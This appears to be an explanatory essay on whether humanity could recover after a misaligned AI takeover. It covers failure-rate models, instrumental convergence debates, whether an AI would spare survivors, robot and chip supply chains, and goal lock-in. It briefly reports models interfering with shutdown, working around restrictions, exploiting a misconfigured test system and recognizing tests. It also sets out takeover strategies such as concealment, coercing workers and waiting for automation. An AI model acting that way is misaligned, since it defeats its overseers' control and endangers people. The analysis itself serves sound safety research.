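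| Situation | *a*′ | *b*′ | *f* | Average life of the AI | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surviving AI | – | – | – | – | 98% |
| Hunted survivors, long-lived AI | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 10,000 years | 15% |
| Hunted survivors, shorter-lived AI | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 500 years | 52% |
| Tolerated remnant that cannot rebuild | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 years | 49% |

When a long-lived AI hunts the survivors, they die out first in 85 per cent of cases. They break through in nearly 11 per cent, and in the remaining 4 per cent the AI fails while some of them are still alive. If the AI lasts only 500 years on average, it fails first in 47 per cent of cases. Nearly all the improvement comes from survivors outlasting the AI more often, without getting any better at fighting it.

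A temporary hazard would do much less harm, even if it were just as deadly while it lasted. Suppose that for one century survivors cannot rebuild and face the same extinction rate of 0.2 per century, and that the danger then ends. They have an 82 per cent chance of surviving the century and, if they do, a 98 per cent chance of recovering afterwards, for an overall chance of 80 per cent. Their chance of recovering is 15 per cent against the long-lived AI, because the danger continues.

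An AI could prevent recovery without raising the death rate, as in the case of the tolerated remnant, where it leaves people alone unless they try to rebuild. The survivors are as likely to outlast the AI as to die out first, and one or the other happens after 5,000 years on average. If the AI's failure rate were ten times lower, at 0.001 per century, the chance of recovery would fall from 49 to 9 per cent. If the AI never failed, the chance would be zero, and the survivors would spend the rest of their existence in something like Ord's unrecoverable dystopia or his world without civilization, depending on how much the AI let them keep.

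Each rate corresponds to part of the argument. The failure rate *f* covers the premises that the AI keeps running and keeps its goals, since an AI that stopped trying to suppress people would affect survivors no more than one that had broken down. The motive premise determines whether *a*′ and *b*′ differ from *a* and *b*. If the AI had no reason to interfere and did no harm by accident, the rates would be the same with or without it, and the second formula would give 98 per cent for any *f*. The ability premise determines how far the AI could lower *a*′ and, if it wanted people dead, raise *b*′. The original rates *a* and *b* represent the assumption that people would otherwise recover.

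The model leaves out several things that could make recovery less likely. It begins with people alive, whereas a takeover might kill everyone. It also assumes that once the AI fails, survivors are as able to recover as if it had never existed. If the AI had stripped the planet of accessible metals, or if people had forgotten how to read during 5,000 years of enforced farming, their chance of recovering might be 50 per cent instead of 98. The tolerated remnant's overall chance would then fall from 49 to 25 per cent. If the AI had made the planet uninhabitable, for instance by changing the atmosphere, its failure would come too late to help anyone.

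Constant rates are also unrealistic. An AI might be most likely to fail in its first decades, while it still depended on power stations and chip factories that people had built, and much less likely to fail later, so survivors' chances would fall over time. The model also counts any recovery as a success, even though the recovered civilization might build another misaligned AI.

Nobody knows the AI's failure rate, *f*, so choosing a single value for it is also a problem. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models civilizations that collapse and rebuild, runs simulations with many different values for quantities such as the initial stock of resources and the depth of the collapse. None of those quantities represents an opponent, but the method would suit *f*. Suppose the AI that rules the tolerated remnant is equally likely to never fail or to fail at a rate of 0.02 per century.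 The average failure rate is still 0.01. But the chance of recovery is zero in the first case and 65 per cent in the second, so the average is 33 per cent, not the 49 per cent that a fixed rate of 0.01 gives. In this model, accounting for uncertainty about how long the AI would last gives a lower chance of recovery than using a single best guess at its failure rate.

### Calling the loss permanent

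Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. In the model, the tolerated remnant has a 90 per cent chance of still being alive under the same AI after 500 years. Even after five centuries of stagnation, its chance of eventually recovering would still be 49 per cent.

On Sienicki and Sienicki's account, anyone claiming permanence must therefore explain why every realistic route to recovery would *stay* closed. If an AI survives, people might still rebuild where it does not look, defeat it or outlast it, or its goals might change. Descriptions of machines hunting people through forests cover only hiding and fighting, not whether the machines will still work in three thousand years. The argument in premises addresses all of these possibilities, but only by assuming that the AI is durable, stable in its goals and competent,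 and each of those assumptions needs its own evidence.

Sienicki and Sienicki also keep the chance of a catastrophe separate from the chance of avoiding a permanent loss once it has happened. If *P* is the probability of an AI catastrophe and *Q* is the probability of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment given that catastrophe, then

probability of permanent loss through a catastrophe = *P* × (1 − *Q*)

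This is the same arithmetic as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, with prevention and response combined in *P*. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe, such as a gradual, irreversible transfer of decisions to machines. They do not estimate any of these quantities.

The argument about a surviving AI affects the estimate of *Q*, not the estimate of how likely a takeover is. If *Q* were 15 per cent, as for the hunted survivors, and an AI catastrophe had a 2 per cent chance, the probability of permanent loss by this route would be 1.7 per cent. But 15 per cent would be too low for AI catastrophes in general, because in some of them the system would break down or people would shut it off.

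A safety measure can make permanent loss less likely and still lower *Q*, the chance of recovery after a catastrophe, because it changes the mix of catastrophes. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which the AI fails soon afterwards, with a 90 per cent chance of recovery, and a 2 per cent chance of one in which the AI survives, with a 10 per cent chance of recovery. The probability of permanent loss is 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6 per cent, and *Q* is 74 per cent. If better monitoring then prevents half of the catastrophes in which the AI would have failed, the probability of permanent loss falls to 2.2 per cent. *Q* also falls, to 63 per cent, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes involve a surviving AI. Someone who looked only at *Q* would conclude that the monitoring had made things worse.

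## Why would a misaligned AI stop people from rebuilding?

A surviving AI could keep people from rebuilding without hating them. It might suppress them deliberately, attacking them because they could one day build a rival AI. Suppression could also be incidental. If the AI's factories needed land and gave off heat, it could cover farms with solar panels or warm the air until crops failed, without ever noticing the farmers. Or it might confine people, letting them live, perhaps comfortably, while making sure they never regained power. It could also treat different groups in different ways and still prevent all of them from recovering.

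### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

The usual argument for expecting such behaviour applies to goals in general. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and in his *AGI-08 Talk* he illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to resist being given a different goal, because it might then stop playing chess. More computers and energy would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason not to take them from people. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them.

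In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Some instrumental goals would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He dislikes calling these "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. People have no urge to fill in tax returns, but most do it because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

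Modest goals may not be much safer. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI keeps checking if it has nothing better to do.

Suppose an AI has taken over, its goal extends thousands of years into the future, and some people are still alive. The AI will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its goal and controls more matter and energy. People who regained industry might switch it off, alter it or compete with it for materials, so it has a reason to stop them from rebuilding. Bostrom similarly writes that such an agent would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats, and adds in a note that people might be threats and are certainly resources.

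He also warns that the thesis predicts what an agent will try to secure, but not how. We therefore cannot use it to predict whether the AI would kill the survivors, guard them or move them somewhere else. The thesis also does not apply to every AI. An AI whose goal concerned only the coming week would have no reason to worry about what people might build in 300 years.

### How far would an AI go for power?

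The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this reasoning fails to separate three claims, each stronger than the last: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will therefore seek it, and that they will seek so much of it that humanity will permanently lose control of its future if they succeed. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI could likewise have some goals that restrain how it pursues others.

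Thorstad accepts that developers will probably build systems that are misaligned to some degree, such as an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A catastrophe requires a far larger error, in which the AI gives much too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans or values something else enough to outweigh it. The known training failures are mostly small and occur in simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys themselves and collected them while ignoring the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on nearly all of human knowledge would go wrong like this. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is weak evidence, though, because a misaligned model could easily give the same answer to a hypothetical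 question.

Thorstad also attacks the mathematical results that seem to support the prediction that AI will seek power. In a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, shutdown is a state that leads to no others, so most ways of assigning rewards to states favour avoiding it. Thorstad imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there, which would mean that people could make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike. But then the number of available states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

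Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis against an earlier paper by Thorstad and against the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney models agents with randomly chosen goals and defines power, roughly, as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes. Such agents are at least as likely to choose a more powerful position as a less powerful one, but many positions cannot be ranked by power.

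Suppose, for example, that there are four possible outcomes. A *veto* lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise the chance of any one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the veto, which rules that outcome out, while the boost leaves a one-in-six chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a one-in-two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. Which option gives an agent more power therefore depends on its goals.

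The ranking is much clearer when an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney concludes that most agents in his model would find this tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or had to sacrifice a lot to get it. He adds that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's, but tends to when they want different things and neither will give way. This would probably be true of a misaligned AI and people trying to rebuild.

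Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a narrower set of tendencies. Even agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance and that preserve their desires. The first tendency might lead an AI to watch survivors closely. But Gallow also argues, as Thorstad reports, that disempowering people could close off options for the AI by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

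Much of this dispute is about whether an AI would try to take over at all, so it matters less once a takeover has happened. The AI might still not bother to stop survivors from rebuilding. It would have little to gain, because it would already control nearly everything, but stopping them might also take little effort. Whether it would do so depends on how dangerous the survivors are, how hard they are to stop and whether the AI cares about them at all.

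Current AI models provide only limited evidence about such motives. During a security test in 2024, OpenAI's o1 found that the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. As Yudkowsky recounts in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, o1 got into the test system through a misconfigured part and started a new copy of the program that printed the answer. In tests during 2025 and 2026, some models also worked around restrictions or interfered with attempts to shut them down in order to finish a task. These cases show that systems trained to solve hard problems can treat human controls as obstacles, but they don't show that such systems have goals lasting for centuries, or how the systems would treat people who were no longer in their way. Good behaviour in tests is not conclusive either, because recent models often recognize that they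 are being tested.

### The threat of a rival AI

Unlike any other animal an AI might leave alive, people have built an AI before. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even if humanity were no match for a superintelligence, the next superintelligence humanity built might be. He thinks the first one would find it easier to kill everybody than to protect all its machines from whatever people came up with next.

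A misaligned AI might stop people from rebuilding because recovery could make them a threat. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* discusses the view that an AI might ignore people in remote places because they would pose no threat, but adds that this would last only until they started rebuilding. For example, a village without electricity might be safe for centuries, but only until its inhabitants learned to make transistors.

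A rough calculation shows how small the threat could be and still matter. Let *p* be the chance that unguarded survivors eventually build a rival, *L* the share of its future resources that the AI would then lose, and *c* the share it would have to spend to prevent this. An AI that cared only about resources would suppress the survivors if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in a reply to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity far below one in a billion while spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. If *c* is a trillionth, *p* is one in a thousand and *L* is a half, the expected loss is one part in 2,000, or 500 million times the resources needed to prevent it. Even if *p* is only one in a million, the expected loss is still 500,000 times those resources.

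Christiano's estimate was part of an argument that an AI would have little need to kill people, and it does support that argument, since guarding them would take so few resources. Soares disagrees. He thinks people would try to evade any monitoring, and that killing them would be much easier than watching them that closely. Another participant replied that several superintelligent police officers per person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive, because the AI would only be making more copies of the security systems it used everywhere else.

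The threat would probably also shrink as the AI grew. In the first years after a takeover, a few engineers with a surviving data centre might be a serious danger. A thousand years later, the AI would have the resources of a solar system, and *p* × *L* might be tiny for a rival that started on one village's computers. The AI would then have less reason to fear a recovery, unless its own machines had begun to fail. But survivors might not last that long, because the AI would find it hardest to guard people, and be most tempted to kill them, while it was still weak.

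### Land, sunlight and heat

Even if people posed no threat to it, a misaligned AI might make the planet unlivable. AISafety.info expects a superintelligence in control of the world to keep doubling its industry, much faster than people ever have. Besides capturing the sun's energy, it might cover the land with data centres and factories whose waste heat scorched the surface, or cool the planet almost to absolute zero so that its computers ran more efficiently. Any of these would kill even people in a remote valley who could have survived a war.

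A misaligned AI might strip Earth for resources even if it could also get them from space. A common objection is that space contains far more energy and matter, but *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) argues that the AI could use both. Stripping Earth would be worthwhile if the AI gained more than it used in the process. The paper estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and that the living matter on it holds about 100 million joules, equal to ten days of sunlight. An AI with good machinery could probably collect that energy using less than it gained, however many asteroids it was mining.

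"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" describes a toy universe divided into regions, each of which is a row of bits. The AI wants as many bits as possible to be 1 in the regions it cares about. Changing a 0 to a 1 takes a unit of energy, and burning a bit yields a unit of energy but destroys the bit. If the AI is indifferent to the region where people live and there are enough 0s elsewhere, its best plan is to burn every bit in the people's region, or all but one. If it does care about that region, it still turns bits there into 1s and burns the rest, whatever the inhabitants would have preferred.

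This simple model assumes an AI that always finds the best plan and always has a use for more energy. An AI that was satisfied with a few power stations would leave most of the planet alone. Yudkowsky thinks companies are unlikely to stop at such a system. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. An AI that is so easily satisfied is also unlikely to be the one that takes over the world.

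Benson-Tilsen and Soares also consider an AI that cares slightly about the region where people live. Let Δ*u* be the largest difference that events there could make to how well the AI thinks things have gone. The AI takes the region's resources if they would improve matters elsewhere by more than Δ*u*. People are safe from this motive only if the AI values what happens to them more than what it would gain from their land and sunlight.

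### Would an AI spare people?

People who expect some humans to survive argue that the AI would give up little by sparing them. In his reply to Soares, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping Earth habitable would slow its expansion, but more likely by a month than by a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people gladly spend much more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks a mind produced by a process as messy as AI training could easily end up caring a little about the civilization that made it.

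He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought the most likely reason was a war between AI systems. A few days' delay would hardly matter to a single AI that ruled everything, but it could decide a war, so an AI at war might not take the time to protect people. A weak AI might also kill people to win the takeover, and some AIs might dislike people or want Earth in particular.

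Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because one AI would probably win quickly. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping actual humans. He thought that getting an AI to care about real people even a tiny bit, once it is highly capable and has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

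Yudkowsky makes the same objection using the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light. For an AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for that light would be like Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger just because he can easily afford to. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that *wanted* people alive could keep them alive with a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, since human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everybody.

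The two sides largely agree about how much an AI would have to give up to keep people alive, but disagree about whether it would care enough to do so. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates the chances in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He estimates that in about a fifth of those cases the motivation would not be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing other AIs or never got round to acting on it. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the AI would have a small motivation to keep people alive and that this would be enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion.

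| Cause of extinction, given a takeover | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The AI actively wants to kill people or transform them | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% |
| All causes | about 25% |

Overall, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. These are guesses, and he calls the notes low-effort. A reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at 10 to 15 per cent at most. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back rather than wait for factories to kill them by accident. He therefore thinks a takeover would probably cause either relatively few deaths or extinction.

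Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that the AI kills everyone. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, they respond to the hope that an AI would conserve people as people conserve wildlife. They think the wish to conserve nature is a human peculiarity that an AI would probably not share. This is a reason to doubt that an AI would have any particular kind of benevolence, but training might still produce some small concern for people. Nobody has examined the goals of an AI capable of taking over the world, so a probability close to zero or one is hard to justify.

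Trade might not protect survivors either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that the stronger country could still gain more by taking the weaker one's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the price of their hay. Survivors of a collapse would have even less to offer an AI than people do today.

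A bargain made before the takeover, when people still had something the AI needed, might work better. Bostrom notes that an agent can have reason to make keeping its promises a final goal, and to let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. People would need a reliable way to inspect the AI's goals, and they would have to ask for more than survival.

The AI might instead leave for space, where most of the matter and energy it could use is found. Bostrom describes self-copying probes that would let it collect these resources with little effort. But it could expand into space without giving up Earth. People could recover only if it left the sun and Earth usable and left no machines behind to watch them. A head start of several centuries might put its distant territory beyond a rival's reach, which would give it less reason to keep watch. Even then, it would leave no guard only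 if it valued what it left behind less than the few resources a guard would use.

### Survival without recovery

An AI could spare everyone and still prevent recovery. The reader who replied to Greenblatt gives an example in which the AI loses one point for each person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives people to use as they like, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as many points as giving up 8 million stars, so it would go to great trouble to keep them alive. But it would never give them a star, because it gains more points by using each star itself.

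The same thing could happen on Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very small motivation to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its own history might keep preserved brains, or a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged, but people kept this way could not rebuild anything.

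Leaving people free could also use up far more of the AI's resources than keeping them alive. Greenblatt estimates that the delay needed to keep people alive would probably use up less than a billionth of the AI's long-term resources. In the illustration above, an AI that left people free to build a rival would lose an expected one part in 2,000 of its resources, which is 500,000 times as much. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would therefore keep them alive but under guard. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that an AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive. An AI willing to give up that much would also accept the risk of a rival, but only if it cared as much about people governing themselves as about their survival.

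The AI might compromise by forbidding only AI research. People could then have hospitals, railways and elections, and might live better than they do now. This would count as recovery if people could change the rules, since they would then be directing their own civilization, but not if the AI could extend the ban to computers or rockets whenever it liked.

For a real recovery, people would need land, energy and materials, and the freedom to use them without an AI veto. An AI might grant this if it valued human self-government for its own sake, or if it had made a promise it could not later break. It might also allow this if it saw no threat in people and had no use for anything they needed. Otherwise, survivors would have to defeat the AI or outlast it. Being spared would help them outlast it, because it lowers the rate at which they die out in the recovery model, but their recovery would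 still depend on the AI failing.

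## How long could an AI keep control without people?

A surviving AI would run on machines that people now build, power and repair. If it killed the people who do this work before it could replace them, its computers would eventually fail and it would lose control. If it could replace them, survivors would have to wait for something else to stop it, which some researchers think could take millions of years.

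### The supply chain behind an AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a test of whether AI still needs people. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using only the chips, power stations, factories and robots it already controlled. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, says today's systems clearly could not do this.

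Electricity would be the first difficulty, because people run the power stations and repair the lines. An AI that kept the power on would soon need spare parts and the factories that make them. Within a decade it would also need new chips, because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models last about five to seven years, according to an essay on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

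Making a new chip starts with very pure quartz from a few mines. Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and chip factories, known as fabs, use lithography machines to etch circuits into the wafers. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are scattered around the world. Their engineers learned much of what they know on the job. That knowledge is not in any manual, and rival companies have found it hard to copy.

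An AI that could not make chips would probably lose nearly all its computing power within a human lifetime. As a rough calculation, suppose it starts with 10 million chips, each equally likely to fail in any year, with an average life of six years. The share still working after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/6), which leaves about 360,000 chips after 20 years and 2,400 after 50. Old chips may fail faster than this, but the AI could make its supply last longer by keeping most of them switched off as spares. The last few thousand chips might still run a few copies of it.

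AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everybody today would probably kill itself too. It might work out in theory how to run a chip factory, but it could not be sure of succeeding without practice. Even robots with perfect hands would have to learn the trades, as people do. People would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade the existing workers to help until it had learned their skills, but it would need the cooperation of very many people in many countries.

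This objection applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI that did not care about its own future might kill everyone and fail soon afterwards, which the essay compares to a murder-suicide. But such an AI would have less reason to take over.

A critic who commented on the AI Impacts essay accepted that an AI would need people for "more than zero days" and thought the interesting question was how many. The critic argued that the essay overstates the difficulties because it includes no attempt to solve them from the AI's side. Another suggestion in the comments was to ask what the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI run without people later. Such a person could stockpile parts or invest in robot factories without anyone finding it odd.

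The claim that practice would give the AI away also looks weak if companies are automating their factories anyway. Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI is good enough, because automation would be faster and cheaper. An AI would not have to practise in secret if its owners already had it running the fab. A patient AI would therefore have a reason to wait, and people would be wrong to take the wait as a sign of safety. But an AI might not be able to wait, for example if its developer was about to replace it with a newer model. Survivors would be most likely to outlast a hasty takeover of that kind.

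### When could AI do without people?

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she debates that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee thinks the chance of this happening within 20 years is less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

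Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what is wrong with today's robots. Cotra suspects the problem is more their brains than their bodies, so better AI could make existing machines useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. A robot can dance, but it struggles to pick up something fragile without crushing it, because it has nothing like the touch sensors and fine control of a human hand. He also worries that robots wear out quickly. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal from small injuries.

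Repair matters because the number of robots at work depends on how long they last:

working robots = robots made per year × working life in years

If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted one week, only about 190,000 would be working at any time. If each lasted five years, there would be 50 million.

Lee bases his caution on experience. Six years before the debate, he watched delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Their company has grown much larger since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He also recalls that the self-driving software of Waymo, Google's sister company, handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. He expects the move from the first fully capable humanoid robot to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable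 ones to take 10 to 20 years.

Some of these delays would not affect an AI that had already taken over, because it would need neither profits nor permits. Delivery robots spread slowly partly because the profits were small, and driverless taxis need permission from regulators. The AI's motors would still wear out, so Lee's point about repair fully applies.

Lee's other main argument is about tacit knowledge, the skills people have but have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks, because demand for chips is high enough to make automating the work profitable. She also expects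 AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and trial and error. Lee accepts that building more fabs would be profitable but doubts automation would help much, since he thinks the routine jobs in a fab are mostly automated already.

An AI without people would also need to automate the mines and workshops that supply chip fabs, where there is less reward for automating each job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many such jobs at once, much as language models learned to write essays and code from the same broad training. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He points out that people have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects but still cannot build anything that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands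 on a branch.

An AI would not need an economy as large as today's to survive. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses the word "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely keep an industry going on their own. No major industry has reached it yet, since output would fall to zero without people. But adequacy might be enough for an AI willing to operate on a smaller scale. If its chips lasted six years, it could keep 100,000 running by making about 17,000 a year.

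### Robots at the end of 2026

The humanoid robot industry is growing fast from a very small base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, including 16,000 in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 estimate.

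Few humanoid robots do useful work. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot thinks only a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working. Agility Robotics, which investors valued at $2.5 billion in November, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of the year and sold no robots. But the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

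Ordinary factory automation is much larger and grows much more slowly. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 570,000 robotic arms are made each year, and that this number doubles every eight years. The arms stay in one place, and people usually bring them parts and repair them. Lee expects this division of labour to last, with machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and people doing the rest. He would treat a rapid spread of useful humanoids as a sign that he was wrong.

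Denain and Rivière also estimate how fast humanoid production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The scarcest parts would be reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Present supplies would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people still run the factories, and they leave out any speedup from robots building robots.

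Cotra guesses that tens of millions of workers now keep AI running. At 5 to 10 million robots a year, factories would need another three to six years to make 30 million, roughly one for each of those workers. They would finish between 2033 and 2036, close to Cotra's date, so manufacturing capacity alone does not rule out her forecast. But the calculation assumes that robots become capable very soon and then last for years, and the robots of late 2026 show little sign of either.

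### Keeping people as workers

An AI that still needed people could take control if it kept some of them as labour. Cotra imagines workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do, so that they need no expertise. Lee agrees that this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI could rule the world by enslaving people, and would need its own robots only to rule a world without people.

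Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers an AI would need. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could do the work that millions of robots could not. Lee thinks the AI would need at least millions of people, because the jobs robots can't do are spread all over the world. For example, someone has to climb telephone poles, and if a vital metal comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to work there.

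The number of workers an AI needed would affect how much power they had. Ten million could sabotage power lines faster than the AI could catch them, and many of them would understand the machines. A thousand could do little, because the AI could watch each of them and find replacements. Cotra therefore worries about small numbers, since a takeover might then need only a few people, either coerced or willing.

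Working for the AI might also do little to prepare people for recovery. Someone who replaces a valve on instructions from an earpiece does not learn why the valve failed. After two generations, the workers might keep a whole industry running but be unable to run any of it without the AI. Once its robots could do the same work, the AI would no longer have a reason to keep the workers alive.

### Preserving goals for millions of years

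An AI that could maintain its machines would also have to keep its goals, or it might lose interest in suppressing people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that a civilization with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, could record its goals in detail and build institutions that would pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

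The argument relies on the fact that computers can copy digital information exactly. Stored data decays, as worn parts and stray particles turn 1s into 0s, but a computer can repair the damage by comparing copies. Suppose it keeps three copies of every bit and takes the majority value. If each copy has an independent chance *p* of flipping between checks, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them flip, which has a probability of

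3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is one in a million, this comes to about three in a trillion. More copies and better codes reduce it further.

Copies in different places protect against larger accidents. Suppose an AI has five sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and rebuilds whatever it loses by the end of the year. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. As with Rodriguez's scattered groups of survivors, this result depends on independence. If a single event also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of destroying every site, the AI will last 10,000 years on average, and adding sites will help only if some are beyond the reach of that event.

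Storing goals is useless unless something acts on them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a world government could use AGI to enforce a constitution forever. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution, give it control over military and police robots, and store copies of the AGI in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original AGI to check that they were still loyal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. A misaligned AI could do the same for its own goals, using an old copy of itself to check the working systems.

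Human rulers have never been able to keep power indefinitely, because they age, their heirs want different things, and they depend on officials and soldiers who may turn against them. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor had denounced him. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had instead uploaded his mind to a computer and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks this regime could have lasted indefinitely if no one outside had interfered. New inventions and foreign rivals have also brought down many governments, but a regime that ruled the whole world and had already discovered nearly everything would face neither.

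A ruler would not need a perfect system at the start. MacAskill supposes that a world government makes itself secure for ten years, uses that time to become secure for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent control depends on how quickly the risk of losing power declines. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in each period, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually lose power. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

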